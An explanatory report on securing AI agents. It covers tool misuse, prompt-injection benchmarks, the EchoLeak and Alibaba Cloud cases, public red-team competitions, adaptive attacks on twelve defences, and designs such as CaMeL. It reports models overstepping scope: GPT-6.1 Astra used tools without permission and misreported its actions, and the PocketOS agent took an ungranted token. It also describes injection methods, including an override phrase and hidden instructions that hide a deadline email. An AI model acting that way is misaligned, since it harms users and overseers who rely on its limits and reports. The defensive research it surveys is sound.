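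The best-known weakness of approval is fatigue. Someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests tends to stop reading them. Meta cites a user blindly confirming a warning as one way a compliant design can still fail. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. This suggests inattention but doesn't prove it, since most of the requests were probably fine. A better test would plant some bad requests among the good ones and count how many of the bad ones people approve.

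With the £5,000 limit and 1% of hostile emails obeyed, an employee who catches 90% of bad refunds reduces the shop's maximum expected loss from £1,000 a month to £100. If boredom lowers the catch rate to 50%, the loss is £500. The £50 limit keeps it to £10 even if employees check no refunds. So the shop would do better to let the tool pay small refunds by itself and have employees check only the larger ones, which should be few enough to read properly.

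Asking people to watch an agent work has similar problems. OpenAI's Atlas browser had a "watch mode" that was meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. When Willison tried it in October 2025 on the code-hosting site GitHub and on an online bank, the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

Makers of coding agents have started to use software for some approvals. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. Meta had written in 2025 that it would research oversight agents for the same purpose, because human checks can be disruptive or ineffective for jobs that run in the background. Boredom doesn't affect a classifier, so it may well be the better reviewer if people are approving nearly everything anyway. But an attacker who finds wording that gets past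 the classifier can use it against every user, whereas human reviewers won't all miss the same thing.

A delay can protect people even if nobody is paying attention when the action happens. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Railway's 48-hour window gives a customer time to notice a missing database. The shop could also hold each refund overnight. Delays suit actions that can be undone. An email can wait in an outbox for ten minutes, but nobody can recall it after it leaves.

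### Agents that consumers set up themselves

A shop may have someone whose job includes deciding what the assistant can access, but consumers now make these decisions alone. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases without being asked, through whatever accounts the user connects.

A user who connects a mailbox and a payment card gives such an agent all three properties in Meta's rule. In Meta's example of what the rule then requires, a travel assistant may search the web and use the customer's private details, but a person has to confirm every reservation and deposit, and the assistant can't open web addresses it has put together itself.

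Consumers can apply least privilege too, for instance by connecting a card with a low spending limit, but few will think of it. The PocketOS case supports Willison's criticism of leaving such decisions to users, since a software company got the same kind of decision wrong. A provider's defaults will probably matter more than its advice.

### Power and the tendency to overstep

Excessive agency describes the system around a model, but some models are also more inclined than others to go beyond what the user asked for. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly for this reason. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model would proceed with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls the problem "scope authorization".

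A developer can address a model's tendency to overstep by training it or, as OpenAI did, by withholding the model, while whoever deploys the model can reduce its power. In the expected-loss calculation, the tendency affects how often something goes wrong and the power affects how large the loss is each time. A model that constantly oversteps can do little harm in a closed test environment, but even a cautious model can do serious harm with one mistake if it has an administrator's login. Both problems contributed at PocketOS, where the agent went looking for a token nobody had given it and found one that could delete everything.

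Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra also wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. This weakens human oversight, because an employee who relied on such a model's account of the morning's refunds could miss a bad one. The shop should take that list from the payment service, which records each refund independently of the model.

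## Tool misuse, or permitted tools turned to the wrong purpose

The payment service's record shows which refunds the assistant paid, but not whether they were justified. If a fraudster who never bought anything talks the assistant into a £60 refund, the entry looks the same as one for a broken mixer.

### From the model's output to a payment

A model learns which tools it has from definitions in its context. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, give the example of a tool that adds two numbers. Its definition contains a name, a short description and an input schema, which lists the values the tool needs, here two whole numbers. The schema for the shop's refund tool might list an amount and an account to pay.

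Suppose the fraudster's email says that a mixer arrived broken, and the model decides to pay. The refund then goes through five steps:

1. The model writes the name of the refund tool, the amount of £60 and the fraudster's account number.
2. The agent's software compares this text with the schema. The tool exists, the amount is a number, and the account number has the right number of digits.
3. The software adds the shop's login for the payment service and sends the request.
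4. The payment service confirms that the login is genuine, that it may issue refunds and that £60 is under the shop's £100 limit.
5. The service pays the money, and the software adds its confirmation to the model's context.

Every check passes, but the payment service never receives the email or the employee's request, so it can't check whether the shop owes anyone £60. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the tools an agent can call from the actions it has authority to take. For example, an agent that may open a document doesn't necessarily have authority to send it to anyone.

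Authority can also lapse before an action takes place. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message that stays in a queue after someone has withdrawn approval for it. Similarly, if the payment service's confirmation gets lost, the assistant may try again and pay the same refund twice.

### Forms of misuse

In *Agentic Security*, a presentation on OWASP's list of risks for agents, Sotiropoulos (2026) explains that attackers can influence which tool an agent picks and which arguments (input values) it supplies. Picking the wrong tool is usually the easiest mistake to catch. For example, if an employee asks for a summary of the morning's complaints, software that limits tools by task could block the assistant from paying a refund.

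A tool call with the wrong arguments is harder to catch than a call to an unnecessary tool, because the task does need the tool. The assistant might refund the right amount to the wrong account, or send someone else an apology containing a customer's order details.

A series of calls can also do harm when each call looks routine. The shop's assistant regularly searches customer files and sends emails, but a search followed by an email to a stranger is a leak. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker's text leads an agent with a tool for clearing out old records to treat current records as old and delete them. The agent then emails a summary, with the affected data, to an outsider. Sotiropoulos describes such sequences as staying "in policy". A monitor has to look at several calls together to catch such a sequence, and Zhou and Zhang describe systems that check the order of calls and how values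 pass between them.

An agent can run up a large bill with only one tool. *OWASP ASI02*, by the software vendor Galileo, says OWASP uses the term "loop amplification" for an agent that repeats a call without limit. If the shop paid 2p for each address lookup, an assistant stuck in a loop could make 50,000 lookups overnight and cost the shop £1,000, even though no single lookup would look suspicious.

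### Causes

An agent may misuse a tool because its user wants it to, as in the AgentHarm tests of jailbroken agents. It may also follow instructions that an attacker has put in an email or web page, or it may make a mistake. Ambiguous instructions make mistakes more likely. For example, "clear out the old orders" could mean last year's orders or last week's.

A tool's own description can also cause misuse. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats tool descriptions as a separate source of attacks, alongside users' requests and the content that tools return. Many agents get tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to models. A dishonest supplier could describe a tool as a spelling checker when it actually copies customer data, and the model would have little reason to doubt the description. Zhou and Zhang describe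 a proposal for suppliers to sign each version of a tool's definition, so that software can detect unapproved changes. The signature identifies the supplier but doesn't show that the description is true.

Some defences work only against particular causes of tool misuse. Screening emails for hidden instructions won't stop misuse caused by a dishonest employee, a misleading tool description or an honest mistake. A check on the call itself, such as a rule that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order, works regardless of why the model wrote the call.

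### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

The best-known tests of tool misuse focus on injected text. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 ordinary requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. Every request leads an agent to read something a stranger could have written, such as a product review. Of the attacker instructions, 30 would cause direct harm, such as an unwanted bank transfer, and 32 would steal data.

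Each case begins as if the agent had already made the correct first call. The agent sees the result, which contains the attacker's instruction. A direct attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool next. For a theft to succeed, the agent must fetch the private data, which GPT-4 generates for the test, and then send it to the attacker. The main score excludes invalid replies, such as those in the wrong format.

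When GPT-4 was prompted to use tools, 24% of the attacks succeeded. The figure rose to 47% when Zhan and colleagues added a stock phrase telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Against a version of GPT-4 with extra training in tool use, about 7% succeeded with or without the phrase. In data-theft attacks without the phrase, the prompted GPT-4 fetched the data 33% of the time and sent it to the attacker in 98% of those cases. A defence that relied on the model to reconsider before sending would therefore have prevented very few thefts.

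*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a more realistic test in which agents carry out whole tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 cases. In the banking setting, for example, one user task is to pay a bill saved in a file, and one attacker goal is to send the attacker as much money as possible.

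Ordinary code scores each case by comparing the simulated accounts, inboxes and files before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another model as a judge because the injected text might fool the judge too. They report the attack success rate and two measures of useful work:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

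The standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time when the attack used the correct names of the user and the model. In the chat setting, where attackers controlled much of the text the agent read, attacks succeeded 92% of the time. One travel goal never succeeded because the agent had to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's details, and it often did only one. More capable models tended to be easier to attack because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task, so a low success rate can reflect an agent's incompetence rather than its security.

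### Results in 2026

Those figures are now out of date. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried one of AgentDojo's attacks on two current models in 20 banking cases each, and neither model carried out the attacker's goal. Both wrote some harmful calls under attack, including payments and password changes, but the defence being tested blocked them.

More varied attacks still work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a Gray Swan test of 272,000 attacks, in which all 13 leading models complied at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the TRAP benchmark, on which six leading models complied with 13% to 43% of attacks. Small models do worse on some newer tests. Wang and colleagues found that 22% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against Qwen3-8B, an open model, compared with 60% on MCP Security Bench, which also includes attacks through tools' definitions.

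Testing with a fixed set of attacks also makes defences look stronger than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that revised its attacks using only whether each attempt had worked. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, had stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but the revised attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Of five defences that had almost entirely stopped the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent remained effective against the revised ones. It checks each tool call against written rules, so it doesn't need to recognise hostile text.

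Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the agent to get its instructions from an email or document than when the user named the action. The shop employee who asks the assistant to "deal with the morning's complaints" is making the riskier kind of request. Ma and colleagues note that people typically leave such details to agents.

A defence can also lower the attack success rate by stopping useful work. In one AgentDojo experiment in *CT0* (2026), a guard model cut successful attacks from 16 in 64 to 4, but also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 in 32 to 13. Another guard did better on both measures, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed tasks.

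As models learn to resist standard attacks, those attacks become a weaker test of any defence placed around the model. *Bounded Agents* avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker had complete control of the model. The result then depends on whether the surrounding software blocks the call.

### What the tests leave out

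*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts published attacks into a grid of four targets and six techniques. InjecAgent, AgentDojo and HarmBench (a jailbreak test) together cover at most 6 of the 24 squares. None tests attacks that disrupt a service, although researchers have published attacks that make a model use 46 times as many tokens. A shop that chooses an assistant for its excellent AgentDojo score therefore won't know how easily an attacker could run up its bills.

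InjecAgent and AgentDojo both assume that neither the user nor the tools are malicious. AgentDojo counts tasks that the agent fails to complete, but that count doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from a damaging mistake. The 2024 version also didn't cover a user who gives an agent several tasks without clearing its context, so it would miss an injection that takes effect only during a later task with more useful tools.

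Zhou and Zhang suggest that tests should also check which unauthorised actions an agent could still take. An assistant might pass all 629 cases and still be able to empty the shop's account. A case that nobody had included could then lead to that loss.

### Design patterns and what they give up

AgentDojo also included a simple defence based on this principle. Before the agent reads any outside text, it chooses the tools its task requires, and the software disables the rest. This reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. If the shop's employee asked for a summary, the assistant could still read mail but could not issue refunds.

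The filter doesn't help when the task and the attack need the same tools, as they do in 17% of AgentDojo's cases. It also fails when an agent can't choose its tools in advance because the choice depends on something it has to read first.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six stricter designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their rule is that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design restricts what the agent can do.

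| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any task that depends on reading a result |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Changing the plan after reading something unexpected |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-form answers and comparisons between documents |
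| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | A planner that can see what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Improvising steps that the program doesn't contain |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Details of the request that would have improved the reply |

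Four of the patterns concentrate on text from outsiders, while the action selector and context minimisation can also limit what a hostile user achieves. In one example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model turns the customer's message into a database search, and the software then deletes the message, so the customer's arguments are no longer in the context when the model writes the quote.

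### CaMeL on a morning's complaint

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, is a code-then-execute design that also tracks where each piece of data came from. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to refund the customer who made the newest complaint if the item arrived broken, and to send an apology.

A privileged model, the only one that can direct the tools, reads the employee's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the newest complaint, extracts the order number, checks whether the item was broken and looks up the order. If the item was broken, the program refunds the price and sends an apology. The privileged model hasn't seen the email, so the email can't add steps to the program.

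The program passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns the order number and a yes or no. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list, the instruction may fool the model, but the model can only return a wrong answer.

Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value. The label shows where the value came from and who may receive it (*SPA*, 2026). The order number came from a stranger's email, while the price and the customer's card came from the shop's own records. Values calculated from other values inherit their labels.

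Before a tool runs, the software checks the call against that tool's policy. The shop might require that the amount and the card come from its order records, and that the order belongs to the sender of the email. If a program took the account number from the email instead, the software would block the payment, however convincing the email was.

With this policy, the fraudster who never bought anything gets no refund because there is no order to match.

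### The cost of checking every value

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) calls CaMeL a leading defence with strong reported results on AgentDojo, but also reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. That is a large loss, though banking is probably a hard setting for such checks. To pay a bill saved in a file, an agent must take the payee's account number from the file, and a strict policy would reject that number because an outsider could have written it. *aiAuthZ* reports the same problem with a strict list of approved payees, which blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new and cut completed tasks from 100% to 80%.

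The shop could loosen its policy to let such payments through, but attackers could then exploit the same exception. *SPA* points out that CaMeL's security depends on people writing correct and complete policies for each tool. If the shop added a tool for store credit and forgot to give it a policy, its careful refund policy wouldn't protect the new tool.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In some programs, a value could reveal a secret without carrying the secret's label, and repeated attempts could leak more than a single run could. Another system, FIDES, uses simpler labels for secrecy and trust but deliberately leaves some flows untracked to stay usable. Garby and colleagues argue that, as a result, someone reviewing a run can't tell an intended exception from a leak.

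They responded with a small programming language for agents, in which every value carries a label and programmers must write every exception explicitly. A computer-checked proof shows that, exceptions aside, changing a secret can't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, apart from whether the program finishes. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This suggests that much of the lost usefulness comes from how CaMeL's checks work and isn't an inevitable result of tracking data, although the comparison covers only one of AgentDojo's four settings.

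Labels can still spread too far. Once the shop's assistant has opened a customer's file, cautious software will treat everything the assistant writes afterwards as confidential, including an email asking a supplier for its opening hours. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied this "label creep" in simulated groups of agents, without running any language models. It measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

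Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because fewer messages passed through intermediaries. Limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped, so the shop could let one agent read customer files and another write to suppliers. But none of the arrangements fully prevented the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels. For example, the shop might release a delivery date from a customer's file without the address. Someone has to decide which details are safe to release, and a mistake would leak sensitive data.

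### Misuse that these designs allow

CaMeL stops a fraudster with no order, but a customer who bought a £40 kettle can still lie about a crack. The quarantined model reads the claim and returns "yes", and the refund goes to the right card for the right amount. The shop's policy has to let the email influence this decision, because otherwise it would block every refund for breakage, but it does limit the loss to £40.

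An attacker can also influence which permitted option an agent chooses. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with hidden text that makes an agent recommend that hotel. The user asked for a recommendation and the hotel is a valid answer, so the agent follows its plan exactly. If the shop's assistant compared couriers, a courier could win the shop's business in the same way.

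Tools that accept free text leave even more room for misuse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. The plan fixes the recipient, but a malicious calendar entry can change the email's text. A shop that used fixed wording for its apologies would avoid this problem, but the apologies would be rather impersonal.

Runaway cost needs a separate limit, because a policy on where values come from doesn't restrict how often a program calls a tool. Misleading tool descriptions also remain dangerous, because the privileged model reads them when it writes the plan.

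None of these designs does much to stop an employee with a grudge. CaMeL takes its plan from the user, so if the employee asks for refunds on a friend's old orders, the privileged model may write a program that issues the refunds. Every amount and card number would come from the shop's own records. The shop would have to limit the employee's own authority, for example by requiring a manager to approve refunds on orders more than a month old.

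## How prompt injection delivers the other attacks

An employee with a grudge can type a request to the shop's assistant. A stranger has no account, so they can only steer the assistant by putting text in something it will read. This is indirect injection, and it can lead to any of the four kinds of abuse.

### From planted text to action

An indirect injection goes through four stages:

1. The attacker plants text somewhere an agent may read it, such as an email, a web page, a product review or a comment in a program's code.
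2. The agent retrieves the text while it works on a legitimate request from someone else.
3. The model treats the text as an instruction, often because it confuses the text's role with the user's.
4. The model writes a tool call, and the software carries it out with the privileges of the user or the firm.

If planted text leads the shop's assistant to pay a refund, the payment service receives a valid request made with the shop's own login, even though the attacker never logs in.

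An attack fails if any stage fails. Let r be the chance that the planted text reaches the model, o the chance that the model then obeys it, and a the chance that the resulting action goes through. The chance of success is

r × o × a

Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a product review that the assistant has a 5% chance of reading. If the model follows 2% of such instructions and the shop's limits let half the resulting actions through, the attack has a 0.05% chance of success. If the fraudster emails the same text to the public inbox, the assistant is almost certain to read it, and the chance rises to about 1%.

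Most tests place the hostile text where it is certain to reach the agent, so r is 1. They overstate the risk from any one piece of planted text, but an attacker can easily plant thousands. Detectors lower r by blocking suspicious text, training the model to resist injected instructions lowers o, and spending limits and human approval lower a.

### Why outsiders depend on it

Outsiders can attack a firm without injection, for instance by stealing a password, but that is an ordinary break-in. A dishonest supplier could write a misleading tool description, and someone who publishes text online might influence what a future model learns. A stranger whose only contact with the shop is its public address can't do either and can only send text.

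If the shop also ran a public chatbot, strangers could type to it directly, but a well-designed one would let visitors see only their own orders. The staff assistant is a better target because it can open every customer's file and pay refunds, and an injection lets a stranger use that access.

### What an injection can lead to

Tool misuse is the most direct result of prompt injection, because the attacker can use the planted text to request a tool call that the agent already has permission to make. Extracting sensitive data takes more steps, since the agent must both reach the data and send it out. This gives the attacker access to data in the agent's context and connected systems. An attacker usually doesn't need an injection to extract text memorised in training, because they can query the same model from their own account.

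An injection exploits whatever functions, permissions and autonomy the developer gave the system, so it can't create excessive agency at the outset. But an agent that can change its own settings may end up with more power than it started with. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes an attack meant to make a coding agent start another agent with permission checks switched off.

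Planted text can also jailbreak a model. An attacker who only wants to read forbidden text would normally ask the model for it directly, so injection is more useful when the text is meant for somebody else. For example, a hidden line in an email could make the shop's assistant show an employee a scam message, which the employee might trust because it came from the assistant.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's emails and documents. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites it as an indirect injection that could steal data without any action by the user.

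An attacker gains nothing from private data that stays on the victim's screen. In many email scams, the victim sends the data out by clicking a link. EchoLeak needed no click, so it used conventional weaknesses in the software around the model to send the data out.

The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. A company can fix the conventional software flaw used in such an attack, as GitLab did, and this closes one route for stealing data. But the model may still treat text in an email as an instruction, so the next attacker only needs to find another route.

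### Instructions in Alibaba Cloud's error messages

Hostile text can also come from a company the user trusts. In early December 2026, Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that its official command-line tool had returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how a developer posting as ZengLeiPro on V2EX, a Chinese forum, discovered the instructions.

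The developer had been running ordinary queries through an agent for about an hour when calls to several services began to fail. Some of the responses contained requests for the agent to send back information that the queries didn't need: the computer's login name and public internet address, the email address in its code-sharing settings, the location of the project's code, and the agent's name, model, task, operating instructions, limits and tools.

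The developer repeated the requests with a separate program to find the source. The connection had a valid security certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. The response appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifier, and small changes to the identifier produced ordinary errors. These checks suggest that the response came from Alibaba Cloud's service rather than a tampered copy of the tool, but the developer ran them all on one computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result.

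Alibaba Cloud called the messages a security countermeasure. It said that frequent calls through an agent had triggered a rule against automated abuse, which blocked the calls and sent a request for details of the task's runtime environment. The company said it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop sending such requests as prompts and to take countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use.

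The company blamed a high rate of requests, but that doesn't clearly explain why a single request with the right identifier also returned the prompt. The earlier hour of heavy use might have marked the developer's setup as suspicious, but the available evidence is inconclusive.

Nobody has shown that any agent returned the data. The developer supplied none, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any from other users. The case is therefore evidence of attempted extraction, whatever the motive, but not of a leak.

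It also shows a limit of trusting content based on its source. The developer had chosen the provider and installed its official tool, and the connection was genuine. The Hacker News points out that a valid certificate shows where a response came from, but doesn't make its instructions safe to follow. An agent should use a provider's error message to learn what went wrong and ignore any requests in it for unrelated information. The user could also block the agent's access to settings it doesn't need, but this wouldn't protect its operating instructions, which are already in its context.

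### What two public competitions found

Gray Swan has run two large competitions in which members of the public attacked AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first, held in March and April of that year. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The table gives the success rates by type of violation.

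| Violation | Direct attack | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Adopting a harmful objective | 7.0% | Not reported |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates are successes divided by user sessions, which probably explains why they are higher than the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded.

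Indirect injection had a higher success rate than direct attacks for every violation tested with both. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, where indirect injection succeeded almost nine times as often. One likely reason is that safety training concentrates on harmful content. A model has good reason to refuse to write malicious code whoever asks, but sending a file or paying a bill is normally harmless, so the model has to detect that the wrong person asked. However, participants could choose what to attack, so the indirect scenarios may have been easier.

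The organisers also retried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. A single query caused violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, most models failed in nearly all of them.

The second competition was harder because an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

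Overall attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the 13 models, and they also varied widely by setting. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that called tools, 3.13% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, but participants attacked it successfully in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, and attacks on it succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer.

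Attacks that beat a strong model often worked on weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Opus. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, also found that attacks developed on small open models didn't carry over to GPT-5. An attacker who wants to hijack the most resistant models will therefore probably need to test attacks on those models directly.

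Participants in the second competition could see the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. A stranger emailing the shop would know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, so an expert could well succeed more often. An attacker outside the competition could also try again after seeing how the agent responded.

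### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

A defence can stop every attack in a standard test and still fail when attackers change their methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study Willison discussed, showed this in tests of 12 published defences. The automated attacks repeatedly generated a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next one. The study also included a contest with more than 500 human participants.

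| Defence | Approach | Main target | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking text by source in the prompt | Injection | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the user's request after outside text | Injection | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adding an optimised warning to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against attacks | Injection | 100% |
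| Meta SecAlign | Training against attacks | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Injection | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Injection | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Detector | Injection | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of whether the input diverts a model | Injection | Over 80% |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | Injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

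The defences were tested differently, so the table can't be used to rank them. Data Sentinel's figure is how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. It is more informative to compare each defence's result with its result on standard tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had held standard AgentDojo attacks to success rates as low as 1%, and Meta SecAlign had held them to 2%.

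On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every case. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had also bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all. A fraudster after a £60 refund might give up much sooner, so a defence that a determined team can break may still save the shop money. All 12 defences also try to improve a model's behaviour or recognise an attack, whereas designs like CaMeL restrict what a fooled model can do, so we can't judge how well those designs work from these results.

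### Detectors

A detector is a separate classifier that screens for injections, much as other classifiers screen for jailbreaks. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested were small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. Developers like detectors because they can add one without changing the main model.

But a successful injection may not look like an attack. Many of the texts that got through contained no obviously harmful content and didn't openly tell the model to ignore the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate emails, since customers often give instructions too.

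Suppose the shop receives 2,000 emails a month, 20 of them hostile, and its detector blocks 90% of the hostile emails and 1% of the rest. It will block 18 hostile emails and about 20 honest ones, so slightly more than half of the blocked emails will be honest. If the model follows the instructions in 1% of the hostile emails that reach it, the detector reduces hijackings from about one every five months to one every 50 months.

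That is a large benefit, but it lasts only while attackers keep sending emails that the detector catches 90% of the time. An attacker who tries different wordings will eventually find one it misses. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers but can't provide security by themselves.

Feedback may make a detector easier to beat. The attacker in AutoDojo learned only whether each attempt had worked, and its success rate against PIGuard reached 28%. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacker the detector's confidence score, and the rate reached 71%. The two tests used different models, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. Still, the shop shouldn't tell senders why it blocked a message, because that would help attackers improve the next one.

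### Training models to resist injection

Resistance training gives a model many injections and rewards it for ignoring them. Nasr and colleagues compare it to earlier work on image recognition, in which models trained against a fixed set of attacks quickly failed against new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks as the model improved, and only against the kinds of attack it covered.

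Developers can generate those attacks automatically, but a larger collection may not make a model safer. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, by running each against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection by trial and error, rewarding each copy when it finished the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. The strongest attack succeeded on 19 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy.

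The researchers made three more comparisons, using another model and another training method. PISmith's collection did slightly worse in two (11 successful attacks to 10, and 8 to 6) and slightly better in the third (5 to 6). Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected model. The study is good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee better resistance, but it's too small to show that they make resistance worse.

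The likely reason is repetition, since an attack program that finds a working technique earns rewards by using it on task after task. Both programs had measures to encourage variety, but these were based on wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one technique may learn to resist only that technique.

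PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, uses a language model to describe how each successful attack works and gives the attack program an extra reward when a successful technique differs from those in earlier attacks. Three models were then trained on the resulting collection of attacks. Attacks that adapted to these models over roughly 250 attempts per task succeeded at most 10% of the time. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against the two small models.

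Training against injections can also make an agent less useful. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the request, but an agent that stops whenever it sees an injection fails its user. It has to ignore a hostile line in an email and still use the rest. Without such training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. When He and colleagues trained it to copy recorded correct actions, it completed only 15% to 16%. After training by trial and error, it completed 26% to 30%.

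PIPETTE avoided most of this loss by training the agent to check whether each action served the user's request before taking it. It also gave feedback on individual words and tool calls instead of a single score for the whole task. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. These models are very small by current standards, so the method may not work as well on the largest ones.

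### Rates for recent models

Commercial models now resist injection much better, but how often attacks succeed still depends on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.6 reports that all 200 attacks failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

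A firm choosing a model therefore needs a figure for the kind of work its agent will do. Resistance also depends on the type of injection. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections in its tests and 97.13% of indirect ones. Cross considers this gap the most important for agents that read outside content. If strangers sent the shop 1,000 emails as effective as the indirect attacks in OpenAI's test, about 29 would succeed.

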